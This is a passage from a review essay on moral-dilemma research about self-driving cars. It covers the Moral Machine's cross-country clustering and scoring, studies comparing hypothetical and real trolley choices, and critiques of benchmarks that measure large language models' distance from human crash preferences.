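Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to. Pedestrians are safer if every car minimises deaths, but buyers have a reason to choose cars that protect their passengers instead. A law could remove the temptation, but participants disliked the law and said it would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car. The researchers therefore warn that requiring cars to minimise deaths in a crash could increase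 deaths overall, if it delayed the adoption of cars that crash less often.

Study 4 gives the clearest evidence for the gap, because the same people rated the same car for others and for themselves. The gap in Study 6 is larger but harder to interpret. That study compares a car under government regulation with an unregulated one, so a general dislike of regulation would also widen the gap. In Study 5, participants thought the sacrifice was about equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm, but they were more willing to have the law impose it on the algorithm.

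The gap is between two kinds of stated opinion, since nobody in these surveys bought a car. The buying questions also came with a description of a fatal crash, which a customer in a showroom probably wouldn't be thinking about. Bonnefon and colleagues describe the gap as a snapshot of opinion on a very new issue and "not guaranteed to persist".

The gap may also depend on how much the passenger stands to lose, since it did not appear in Krügel and Uhl's German survey, where protecting a larger group meant accepting only a slightly higher risk.

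Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, came closer to the decision a buyer would face by asking 1,032 Koreans to choose between self-driving cars. The cars differed in price, yearly accident probability, who was liable for an accident, whether the algorithm was personalised, and whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on people's choices. People were much more willing to accept a car if it had a lower accident probability, and if the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver.

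This doesn't refute the 2016 result, since the country, the year and the question were different. Opposing preferences may also have partly cancelled out, because men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. The experiment measured hypothetical purchases, but it suggests that crash ethics matter less to buyers when they can also consider ordinary safety and liability.

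### From imagined harm to real harm

Researchers can compare hypothetical and real choices in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can test whether a group's average choice changes when the harm is real, or whether a person's hypothetical answers predict what that person will do. The average can change even if the people most willing to cause harm in the hypothetical case are still the most willing in the real one. It can also stay the same when hypothetical answers don't predict what individuals do.

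*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared what some Belgian students said they would do with what others did. In the laboratory, 192 students saw a cage of five mice and a cage with one mouse, both wired to an electroshock machine. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a very painful but non-lethal shock from the five mice to the one. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do. The students in the laboratory did not know beforehand that no mouse would be shocked.

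In the laboratory, 16 percent of the students left the shock on the five mice, while 34 percent of those who read about it said they would (p = 0.017). Virtual-reality studies of the footbridge dilemma mostly found a change in the same direction, towards harming one to save more. When the researchers asked the laboratory students afterwards how sure they had been that the shocks were fake, the average answer was 55 percent. Hindsight may have raised that figure, since the timer had already run out without a shock. Taking the students' scepticism into account did not change the results.

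The dispute was mainly about the second comparison. All the students had also rated ten standard dilemmas, and those ratings predicted what students said they would do about imaginary mice but did not significantly predict what they did with real ones. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict behaviour.

Evans and Brandt objected that a significant result and a non-significant one do not show that the two differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, and called their data "dramatically underpowered" for that test.

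Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*. They subtracted one rating from the other, since the students had rated both acting and not acting in each dilemma. The difference fell just short of significantly predicting the real choice (p = 0.077), and a Bayesian test gave almost equal support to a link and to no link. Bostyn and Roets replied that the subtraction discards information and assumes that the two ratings are equally variable, which they were not. Their objection is reasonable, but a conclusion is not secure if it depends on how one combines the two ratings.

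Plunkett and Greene also argue that trolley dilemmas were never meant to predict behaviour. They say the dilemmas are useful because people respond differently to the switch and footbridge cases, which helps researchers separate the mental processes behind moral judgment. This is a good defence of the dilemmas as a tool for psychologists, but it is little help to a carmaker who wants to know what customers will do.

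Others had compared real and hypothetical choices before, as Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. In one of their earlier experiments, participants' choices affected how donated meals were distributed to children. Bostyn and Roets consider this a different kind of decision, because the children gained meals whatever the participants chose.

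In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a larger successor to the mouse study, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive painful electric shocks or redirect the pain to a third person. Unlike in the mouse study, the shocks were real. According to the paper's summary, answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately predict" these choices. Bostyn describes the same link as "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. The best current answer is that hypothetical judgments predict behaviour, but weakly. The sex of the people who might be shocked had no significant effect, which fits the earlier evidence that few people want a car to take sex into account.

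Each participant then faced the choice again after watching the shocks. About a third switched, and most of them did so to share the pain more equally. One person had already suffered, so the moral question was no longer the same. A researcher who recorded only the button presses might mistake these reasoned changes for instability.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used money instead of pain and a much longer interval. In this preregistered study, 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier decided which other participants would lose a one-dollar bonus. Their old answers predicted their new choices to a statistically significant degree. Some part of people's moral outlook therefore seems to last for years, even if single answers change within a week. However, losing a dollar is far less serious than losing a life, and statistical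 significance alone doesn't show that the prediction was accurate.

In all these experiments, people made the choice themselves. A company that programs a car decides months ahead and without time pressure, so a considered answer to a hypothetical question may resemble its decision more closely than a button press in a laboratory does. The weak link between people's answers and their behaviour is a bigger problem for anyone who uses surveys to predict what people will buy, ride in or protest against.

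### What robotaxi passengers can tell us

People in several American and Chinese cities can now pay to ride in driverless cars, a real behaviour that the 2015 surveys could not observe. Passengers ride without being told whom the car would save in an unavoidable crash, so uncertainty about crash ethics does not stop at least these people from riding. That fits the Korean finding better than it fits a literal reading of the 2016 surveys, in which the typical participant was lukewarm about buying even a car that would protect them.

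Robotaxi use doesn't test the social dilemma, because passengers don't choose between a car that would sacrifice them and one that wouldn't. They may assume the car protects them, or never think about it. A short ride is also a smaller commitment than buying a car for one's family, and people may choose it for the price, the waiting time or the novelty.

The number of rides is a poor measure of public opinion for other reasons. It rises when companies add cars or open in new cities, even if nobody's attitude has changed. Passengers also select themselves, as the Moral Machine's visitors did, so the count leaves out people who would never get into a driverless car. It also leaves out pedestrians, who share the street with these cars whether or not they approve of them.

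## Do the findings hold across countries and cultures?

Most of the vignette experiments described so far recruited Americans or Europeans, so their results may depend on where the participants grew up. The Moral Machine experiment covered many more countries and compared them. People in two countries can differ in which outcome they prefer, or only in how strongly they prefer it. There is much better evidence that people in different countries share the same preferences than there is about how strongly they hold them, and news reports have often confused these two kinds of difference.

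### How the Moral Machine sorted countries

Awad and colleagues located visitors by IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet, and kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. The smallest had 101 and the largest 448,125. They calculated the nine AMCEs for each country, then standardised them and measured how far apart any two countries were:

$$z = \frac{\text{country's AMCE} - \text{average AMCE}}{\text{standard deviation across countries}} \qquad d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (z_{k} - z'_{k})^2}$$

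Here *z* and *z′* are the two countries' standardised scores, and *k* indexes the nine attributes. A clustering program started with each of the 130 countries in its own group. At each step it merged the two groups whose merger added least to the differences within groups, until one group remained.

Awad and colleagues describe the result using three clusters of countries. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and mostly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence.

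The preference for sparing the young and people of high status was much weaker in the Eastern countries than in the other clusters, and much stronger in the Southern countries. The Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The Western countries had a stronger preference for staying on course. All three clusters had similar preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for sparing people who crossed legally.

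The clusters roughly resemble a well-known map of world cultures by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine groups, the same as the number of cultural regions on the map, 59 percent of the countries belonged to the region most common in their group, far more than in random groupings. But one group included the United States, Vietnam and Tunisia, and another included France and Mongolia.

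Clustering programs always produce clusters, even when countries differ only gradually, and the researcher decides how many to report. Awad and colleagues ran two statistical checks. On one, a different rule for merging groups did better than theirs whenever there were fewer than ten groups. On the other, their rule did better than that alternative, but a different clustering method did better still. The labels "Western", "Eastern" and "Southern" are therefore convenient summaries and don't show that the world has three moral cultures.

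Standardising also gives every attribute equal influence. In the published plots, countries' AMCEs range from about 0.3 to 0.7 for sparing humans over pets, but only from about 0 to 0.1 for staying on course. After standardising, the small differences between countries on staying on course count as much as the large differences on sparing humans over pets.

Small samples add noise. If 100 people complete one session each, they answer 200 age dilemmas. The standard error of the country's AMCE for age is then at least

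$$2 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.745 \times 0.255}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

which gives a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. The lowest and highest countries are only about 0.3 apart on age, so chance alone could move a small country a long way up or down the list. In the clustering, a country with 101 respondents counts as much as one with 448,125.

Cluster averages can also hide large differences between neighbours. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that Japan ranked first for sparing pedestrians over passengers and China 116th. The three clusters look alike on this attribute, but Japan and China, both in the Eastern cluster, are at almost opposite ends of the ranking. China ranked 9th for sparing people who cross legally, and India 97th.

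### A score of zero is not indifference

The Moral Machine has a public results page where visitors can click on a country and compare its preferences with the world average. The page does not show AMCEs. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, worked out how it converts them, checking the page's scores against the project's open data. For each attribute, the page uses

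$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{country's AMCE} - \text{lowest AMCE}}{\text{highest AMCE} - \text{lowest AMCE}}$$

across 117 countries. The country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1, however close together they are.

Japanese visitors saved the larger group in about 69 percent of these dilemmas, compared with about 75 percent worldwide. The Japanese figure comes from an AMCE of 0.374, which converts to a share of choices by adding 1 and dividing by 2. Japan's score of 0.00 for sparing more lives therefore doesn't mean that its visitors were indifferent to the number of lives saved.

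The same correction matters for age. Ng and Kasneci report that excluding two small territories, Guernsey and Réunion, lowers the highest AMCE for sparing the young from 0.642 to 0.585 and changes the scores of the four countries they studied by up to 0.12. These figures imply that the lowest AMCE was about 0.32, so the scores can be converted back to AMCEs.

| Country | Score for sparing the young | Approximate AMCE | Approximate share of choices sparing the young |
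|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.50 | 75% |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.39 | 70% |
| China | 0.10 | 0.35 | 67% |

American visitors chose to spare the young in about three choices out of four, and Chinese visitors in about two out of three. The US score is still six times China's because the scale from 0 to 1 covers only the range from about 66 to 79 percent.

Awad and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese respondents preferred to spare the young, though less strongly than respondents from most other countries. Mind Matters (2018), a news and commentary site about AI, wrongly reported that these respondents tended to save older people over younger ones. The researchers also found a preference for saving women in nearly all countries, but Quartz wrongly reported that Eastern nations had none.

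Ng and Kasneci describe a score of 0.50 as the median country's strength of preference, but the formula makes it the midpoint between the two extremes. If most countries are close to the top, the median will be well above 0.50. A country's score also depends on which other places are on the list. Removing Guernsey and Réunion can change it by 0.12, even though its own people's answers stay the same.

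Ng and Kasneci confirm that three preferences had the same direction in all 130 countries, with positive AMCEs for sparing more lives, the young and people of high status. But the way a question is asked can produce the same preference everywhere. The Moral Machine's own visitors mostly abandoned the preference for high-status people when they could use a slider to ask for equal treatment.

### Can website visitors speak for a country?

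Self-selection also complicates comparisons between countries, because the kind of person who visits the site may differ from one country to another. The site was only in English until the team added nine languages between November 2016 and March 2017, so the first visitors from Japan or Brazil either read English or relied on the pictures. The study also identifies a visitor's country by IP address, which shows where the device is, so an American student in Seoul counts as South Korean.

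The mix of men and women among visitors can explain only a small part of the variation between countries in sparing female characters. If 90 percent of one country's visitors were men and 50 percent of another's, the 6-point gap between men and women on this preference would change the share of choices sparing women by 2.4 points, or the AMCE by about 0.05. By comparison, countries' AMCEs for sparing women range from about 0 to 0.3.

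Unmeasured differences among participants could matter more. People who play an online game about driverless cars may be fairly ordinary in a rich country but part of a small, educated and well-off minority in a poor one. Visitors from more unequal countries showed a stronger preference for high-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that this may be because more of those visitors were high-status themselves, which would not require any difference between the countries' moral cultures.

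The main defence of the Moral Machine's country scores is that they agree with outside evidence. Countries that differ more from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, also tended to differ more from it in the Moral Machine (a rank correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that the scores are not just noise, but weaker evidence that they are unbiased, because a bias that depends on a country's wealth or education would also correlate with outside measures.

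### What a correlation between countries can explain

Awad and colleagues compared the country scores with several cultural and economic measures, including individualism and the World Bank's rule of law index. Individualism is the degree to which people in a society look after themselves and their immediate families rather than a wider group. The rule of law index measures confidence in courts, police and contracts.

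| Country measure | Preference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More lives over fewer | 0.50 |
| Individualism | Humans over pets | 0.47 |
| Individualism | Young over old | 0.43 |
| Rule of law | Humans over pets | 0.32 |
| Rule of law | Lawful over unlawful | 0.30 |
| Rule of law | More lives over fewer | 0.23 |
| Rule of law | High status over low | −0.30 |

Respondents in richer countries also more strongly preferred to spare people who cross legally, and those in countries where women's health and survival compare better with men's more strongly preferred to spare women. Most of these relationships are moderate at best. A rank correlation of 0.30 means one ranking accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other.

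These figures describe countries and may not hold for the individuals in them. Suppose the visitors from two countries divide into individualists and others.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists among visitors | 20% | 80% |
| Individualists' choices that save the larger group | 66% | 79% |
| Other visitors' choices that save the larger group | 71% | 84% |
| All choices that save the larger group | 70% | 80% |

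People in Country B are more individualistic on average and save the larger group more often. Yet within each country, the more individualistic people save the larger group less often than the others do. Some other difference between the countries must explain the gap, perhaps schooling, traffic or how people heard about the website. The ecological fallacy is drawing a conclusion about individuals from group averages. To show that individualism makes people care more about numbers, researchers would at least have to measure both in the same people.

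The individualism scores also have a narrow basis. They come from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's research, which used 30 questions and relied largely on IBM employees. The Moral Machine comparison therefore largely relates the opinions of IBM staff to those of website visitors, often decades later.

Countries are not independent pieces of evidence. Norway and Denmark share much of their history, so finding the same pattern in both is less informative than finding it in Norway and Peru. The researchers used genetic distance between populations, based on genes that don't affect behaviour, as a measure of how long ago the populations separated. Populations more closely related to that of the United States tended to make choices more similar to Americans' (a rank correlation of 0.58), although a regression that also took geographic distance into account explained only 6 percent of the variation.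 Ordinary significance tests treat each country as a separate case, so if people in related countries answer alike, the tests make correlations across countries look more certain than they are.

### Trolley problems in 42 and 45 countries

The two largest international studies of sacrificial dilemmas used scenarios with human agents, so they test whether moral judgments in general are similar across countries, but not whether judgments of machines are.

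The first study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), used a separate part of the Moral Machine website to collect answers from 70,000 people between June 2017 and March 2019. It included every country with at least 200 complete responses. Visitors saw the switch, footbridge and loop dilemmas in random order and decided what "the man in blue" should do. The loop dilemma is like the switch dilemma, except that the side track leads back to the five people, so the trolley will still kill them unless the body of the person on the side track stops it.

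On average across countries, 81 percent of visitors chose the sacrifice in the switch dilemma, 72 percent in the loop and 51 percent on the footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. In Many Labs 2, an earlier 19-country project, two countries showed the opposite order for the switch and the loop, but each had only about 39 people per dilemma and neither difference was statistically significant. Even if the order is universal, we would expect small samples to reverse it sometimes by chance.

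The level of support varied much more. American visitors were far more willing than Chinese or Japanese visitors to sacrifice one person, as earlier studies had found. But Americans were among the most willing in the West, while Chinese and Japanese visitors were among the least willing in Asia. Comparing only these countries, as many researchers had done, therefore exaggerates the difference between East and West. Comparisons of two countries can also fail to replicate. One earlier study found Russians less willing to accept the sacrifice than a group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but a larger study found no such difference between Russians and Americans.

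Awad and colleagues link the differences in level to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. People who endorse the sacrifice strike others as less trustworthy, which harms them more where friends are hard to replace. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with support for the sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. The correlations remained after the researchers accounted for individualism, wealth and religiosity.

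The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Most of the pattern comes from Asian countries, and the analysis included only six. For the loop, the 95 percent confidence interval for those six runs from 0.05 to 0.98. Researchers had also shown the loss of trust only in Western countries, where the theory says it should matter least. The sample was again skewed. Of the roughly 20,000 people who gave demographic information, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were younger than 32, and 73 percent had been to college.

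*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated an American experiment in 45 countries on every inhabited continent, using a network of laboratories instead of a popular website. The original experiment varied whether the agent uses personal force, such as a push, and whether the victim's death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. In that experiment, personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable to participants, especially when the death was a means.

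Bago and colleagues found that personal force affected people's judgments in all three groups of countries, Western, Eastern and Southern. The combined effect of force and intention appeared in the Western group. In the other two groups, the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded, so the evidence there was inconclusive. Exclusion rules that look routine can therefore determine whether an effect seems universal. The researchers also found no strong link between individualism and people's judgments. This doesn't directly contradict the Moral Machine's correlations, since the dilemmas differ, but it gives little support to individualism as a general explanation.

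Awad and colleagues infer that the order comes from basic mental processes, not cultural norms, because it is universal. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this inference. The objection is fair, because cultures can share norms. If every society taught children not to push people off bridges, researchers would find the same order everywhere even without an inborn rule.

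### Everyday risk in eight countries

The strongest evidence that people in different countries agree about self-driving cars concerns ordinary driving. Krügel and Uhl compared preferences about traffic risk in eight countries with different cultural backgrounds and describe the results as strikingly similar. In all eight, participants were unwilling to make minimizing accident probability the only goal.

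If the almost 11,000 participants were spread evenly, each country had about 1,375. That is enough to estimate a percentage to within about 3 points and to detect a difference of about 4 points between two countries. Small samples are therefore unlikely to explain the similarity, although they might explain it in the coal mine experiments.

The finding is compatible with the differences between countries in the Moral Machine, because countries may agree about how to share small risks and still disagree about how much age should matter in a crash. Participants in the German survey that preceded this study did not have to rank the young against the old or executives against homeless people. But the study covered only eight countries, so its results may not hold elsewhere.

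### When the same question means different things

Comparisons between countries require measurement equivalence, which means that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in each group. Good translation is necessary but not sufficient. The Moral Machine team used back-translation, in which one person translates the text, another translates it back, and the team compares the result with the original. This catches mistakes and missing words, but it can't show whether a correctly translated word covers the same behaviour in both languages.

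*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, a 2025 study of Chinese and American participants, notes that the everyday concept of immoral behaviour differs between Eastern and Western cultures. If one language's word for "immoral" applies mainly to serious harm and another's also covers rudeness, people who disapprove equally of a robot's decision might give different answers when asked how immoral it was.

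People also use rating scales differently. As a simple model, suppose that

$$\text{rating} = a + b \times \text{judgment}$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the country. In both of two countries, people's real judgment is that a human deserves 40 points of blame and a robot 60. In the first, people report this exactly (*a* = 0, *b* = 1). In the second, they avoid strong answers (*a* = 10, *b* = 0.5).

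| | Human | Robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country's ratings | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Second country's ratings | 30 | 40 | 10 |

A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that people in the second country blame everyone less and care half as much about the difference between humans and robots. The averages would still correctly show that people in both countries blame the robot more. This is one reason to trust the direction of an effect, when countries share it, more than differences in its strength.

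The Moral Machine avoided some of these problems by using pictures and a choice between two outcomes instead of a rating scale. When its researchers kept only answers from people who had not opened the written description, they found nearly the same clusters of countries, with some changes among those linked to France, so language explains little of the grouping. But visitors still had to interpret the pictures. Awad and colleagues suggest that visitors from countries with weak institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers because they were used to seeing people break rules without punishment. If so, a figure crossing on red may look reckless to a visitor from Germany but ordinary to someone from a city where hardly anyone waits for the light.

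Even when people give the same answer, their reasons can differ. Someone may refuse to sacrifice one person because they think killing is wrong, or because they are generally reluctant to act. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a comparison of Americans and Japanese that used a method for separating these motives from concern for the consequences. Ordinary dilemmas, including the Moral Machine's, combine all of these in a single choice.

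### Who is missing

The best-supported findings across countries concern the direction of people's preferences. Internet users in many countries lean towards saving more lives and younger people when they must choose, and people in every country studied find it easier to divert a trolley than to push someone in front of it. There is also good evidence that the strength of these preferences varies between countries, but where a particular country ranks is often uncertain, and the proposed causes of the variation are still hypotheses.

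The evidence on how people judge machines is much poorer. Apart from Komatsu's Japanese study and a few experiments in Europe, researchers have tested the human–machine asymmetry mostly on Americans. The two large trolley studies can't fill this gap, because we can't infer how people in a country would judge a robot that pulled a switch from their willingness to let a man pull it.

Africa is the largest gap in geographic coverage. The Moral Machine's comparison covers 130 countries and territories, but only six are states in sub-Saharan Africa: Angola, Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa. It counts Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man as separate countries but omits Ethiopia, which has more than 100 million people. The 42-country trolley study included no African country.

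Within the countries that do appear, the data provide little information about people who are old, poor or offline, or who have little schooling. The Moral Machine was available in ten languages, but not in Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian or Swahili, so many people in India and Indonesia could take part only through pictures or a second language. Researchers have also seldom studied people in small traditional communities. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes one of the few exceptions, a study in which indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for the greater good.

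## Can the findings set defaults for AI systems or rules in law?

A carmaker might consult the Moral Machine about a crash that will kill either a child or a pensioner. It would need different evidence to predict how the public would react to each death, to decide how to program its cars, and to persuade a government to make every manufacturer program them the same way.

To predict a reaction, the company needs answers that correlate with later behaviour, such as protests, boycotts and complaints to legislators. Whether the reaction is fair doesn't matter for this purpose, because a company that expects public anger should prepare for it even if the anger comes from prejudice.

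A default is what a system does unless somebody instructs it otherwise. To choose one, a designer needs to know what people think designers should program. In Chen and Xie's coal mine experiment, this differed from what people thought a robot should do. The designer must then decide whether to follow people's views. Designers can revise a default later, so moderately good evidence may be enough when little is at stake.

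A binding rule applies even to people who disagree with it, and a rule about crashes may determine which of them die. Lawmakers owe those people a justification, and a survey can provide only part of it.

So far, researchers have used Moral Machine data mainly to design and test AI systems. The data has had little influence on the main legal texts on self-driving cars.

### From voting to benchmarks

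In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues, including three of the Moral Machine's researchers, proposed a voting-based system for ethical decision making. The system first learns a model of each participant's preferences from their choices in the game. When it faces a new dilemma, it combines the models and selects the outcome that the participants would probably have voted for. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that Awad had described the original experiment as purely descriptive, but this proposal used the same data to decide what a machine should do.

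Other researchers had similar ambitions. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes turning the survey's scenarios into comparative costs as "the first step in creating a model that can ethically make these decisions".

A system built from Moral Machine votes is limited by the choices the game offered. Visitors could not vote to ignore a pedestrian's sex or status, so a model of their votes has no direct record of that preference. If someone spared an executive over a homeless person because the game required a choice, the model would treat that as a preference for executives.

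Researchers have since turned the data into a yardstick for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 written dilemmas each. A model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". The researchers calculated its nine AMCEs and measured how far they lay from the human ones:

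$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

Here *mₖ* is the model's AMCE for one of the nine attributes and *hₖ* is the human one. A model that matched the human AMCE on every attribute would score zero. Among the tested models, all from 2024 or earlier, GPT-4 came closest, with distances from 0.6 to 0.8. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.2, and two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 scored about 2.0.

### What a short distance rewards

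The published human AMCEs make it possible to work out the score of some hypothetical models.

| Hypothetical model | Distance from humans |
|---|---|
| Copies all nine human preferences | 0 |
| Ignores status, copies the rest | 0.35 |
| Ignores age, status, fitness and gender, copies the rest | 0.63 |
| Always saves humans over pets and more lives over fewer, copies the rest | 0.65 |
| Tosses a coin in every dilemma | 1.07 |

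The third row is the square root of 0.49² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12². When Bigman and Gray gave people the option of ignoring personal traits, large majorities wanted gender, fitness and status ignored. A model that ignored personal traits could never score better than 0.63 on this measure, and to improve it would have to favour the young, the rich, the fit and women.

The fourth row is odder, because a model that always saves a person over a cat ends up slightly further from the human average than one that ignores all four personal traits. Hardly anyone would object to a car that always made this choice, but humans in the game sometimes saved the cat, perhaps because some misread a picture, clicked carelessly or disliked the character on the other side.

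Claude 3 Opus, with a score of 1.2, was no closer to humans than the coin-tosser, and neither was the typical open-source model. But unlike the coin-tosser, Claude 3 Opus strongly preferred humans to pets. The coin-tosser's score is based on the published human AMCE of 0.51 for saving more lives. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto give that AMCE as 0.6 or 0.7, which would raise the coin-tosser's score to between 1.1 and 1.2.

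Social status accounts for more than a quarter of that model's squared distance from the human benchmark. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that Claude 3 Opus and two related models favoured low-status people, with an AMCE of about −0.3, and they count this as divergence from human values. The human AMCE is 0.35, so status adds (0.35 + 0.3)² = 0.42 to the squared distance. But when visitors to the Moral Machine could set their preference with a slider, most chose equal treatment on status. If equal treatment is the target, the right AMCE is zero, and the three models are slightly closer to it than the human benchmark is (0.30 away rather than 0.35).

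GPT-4 reversed only one human preference, slightly favouring overweight people. The best-scoring family of models therefore shared the visitors' preference for high-status people.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto also note that Germany's ethics code for self-driving cars requires equal treatment whatever a person's demographic group, and they regard the models' biases as an obstacle to meeting it. That is a reasonable concern, but their distance measure works against it, because a model that met the requirement would be penalised for doing so.

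A larger study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The distance from humans fell by about 21 percent for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for about half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer to humans. The fitted coefficients imply that this reasoning cut the distance by about 30 percent for a model with one billion parameters and by 9 percent for one with 100 billion.

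Part of this trend is clearly an improvement. The fitted line gives a one-billion-parameter model a distance of about 1.4 and doesn't fall below the coin-tosser's score until around 10 billion parameters. Some small models in the earlier study favoured pets over humans or small groups over large ones, and a larger model that loses those preferences gets a better score for a good reason. But learning to favour executives also improves its score, and the distance is a single number, so it can't show which of these happened. At the estimated rate, a hundredfold increase in size would bring a model from 1.0 to 0.63, the best possible score for a model that ignores personal traits. To score any better, a model would have to copy the disputed preferences to some extent.

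Takemoto calls the framework "a validated instrument for measuring moral preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas" and cites the original Moral Machine study in support. That study is good evidence of what its visitors chose, but validating a benchmark for AI also requires evidence that people find a model's decisions more acceptable when its distance is smaller. Takemoto acknowledges that researchers have not yet shown that shorter distances are linked to better moral judgment in practice, and that the benchmark mostly reflects people in Western countries. Takemoto still recommends larger models or reasoning models for safety-critical uses based on these distances.

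Ng and Kasneci used the Moral Machine's country scores as a benchmark for decisions outside traffic. In their audit, a robot must decide whom to help first, for example whether a chief executive or a homeless patient gets a rehabilitation session. They compared the choices of four language models with the country scores and sorted the results into seven categories, from calibrated to most severe failure. DeepSeek R1, working in English for the United States, put the higher-status person first only 3 percent of the time, and 10 of its 12 sets of answers on status fell into the two worst categories.

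The researchers say that their audit is descriptive rather than prescriptive, that the data may reflect existing power structures, and that rights should limit what robots do. These qualifications are important, but a ranking by severity still encourages developers to try to improve their position in it. When Ng and Kasneci added examples of each country's tendencies to the prompt, the share of status results that followed the country ranking rose from 31 to 81 percent, a change that a hospital would be unlikely to want in a system it used.

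### Asking which policies people could accept

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for policies that a society could consent to, rather than the policy that best matches its average opinion. They propose ruling out a policy if too few people approve of it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if a clearly better policy is available.

Their basic rule for protecting minorities gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. In an electorate of 100 people with 100 possible policies, a group of 20 can block a policy if none of them approves of it and they all prefer the same 81 or more policies to it. Older voters, even if heavily outnumbered, could use this veto against a policy of always sparing the young, a protection they don't have under an average such as the AMCE.

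The basic rule can still let through a policy that most people reject, if the objectors don't agree on enough better ones. Dong and colleagues therefore also propose a version in which a group's power depends on how many people support the policy:

$$\frac{\text{number of people in the group}}{\text{number who approve of the policy}} > 1 - \text{share of policies the whole group prefers}$$

If 60 people approve of the policy, the group of 20 has a ratio of one third and needs to agree on at least 67 better policies to block it. If 49 approve and 51 object, the objectors' ratio is above 1, so they can always block it.

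The researchers tested these rules in 60 simulated elections, each with 100 artificial policies, using preferences learned from 137 Moral Machine participants. In every election, the basic minority rule accepted at least one policy that fewer than half the participants approved of. Every election also had at least one policy that all participants approved of, which is surprising given how much people disagree on this subject.

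But Dong and colleagues generated the 137 people's approvals instead of asking for them. They either counted each person's highest-ranked policies as approved or checked how often a policy agreed with the person's preferences in sampled dilemmas. Someone who would refuse consent to any policy that takes status into account had no way to say so. The test shows that the rules behave differently from one another, but not which crash policies the public would accept.

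Dong and colleagues also tested kidney allocation, where in 37 of 60 elections a plain majority rule accepted policies that a minority could have blocked under the basic rule. This is a good reason not to equate majority support with consent. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the rule the designer chooses. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's opinions can't replace moral commitments and only moves them elsewhere, often out of sight. In the consent model, somebody must still decide how much approval is enough and how strong a minority's veto should be, though Dong and colleagues at least make those decisions explicit.

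### What the legal texts require

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published its code in June 2017, more than a year before the Moral Machine's results appeared. Most of the preferences that players showed in the game have a counterpart in the code.

| Moral Machine preference | AMCE | German ethics code |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Required |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Programming to reduce injuries in general may be justifiable, but offsetting victims against one another is prohibited |
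| Young over old | 0.49 | Prohibited |
| High status over low | 0.35 | Prohibited, as a distinction by personal features |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | Prohibited |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Prohibited |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who don't |

The strength of a preference is a poor guide to how the commission's code treats it. The commission ruled out acting on the preference with the third-largest effect in the table, but it firmly protected uninvolved pedestrians, whom visitors to the Moral Machine favoured only slightly.

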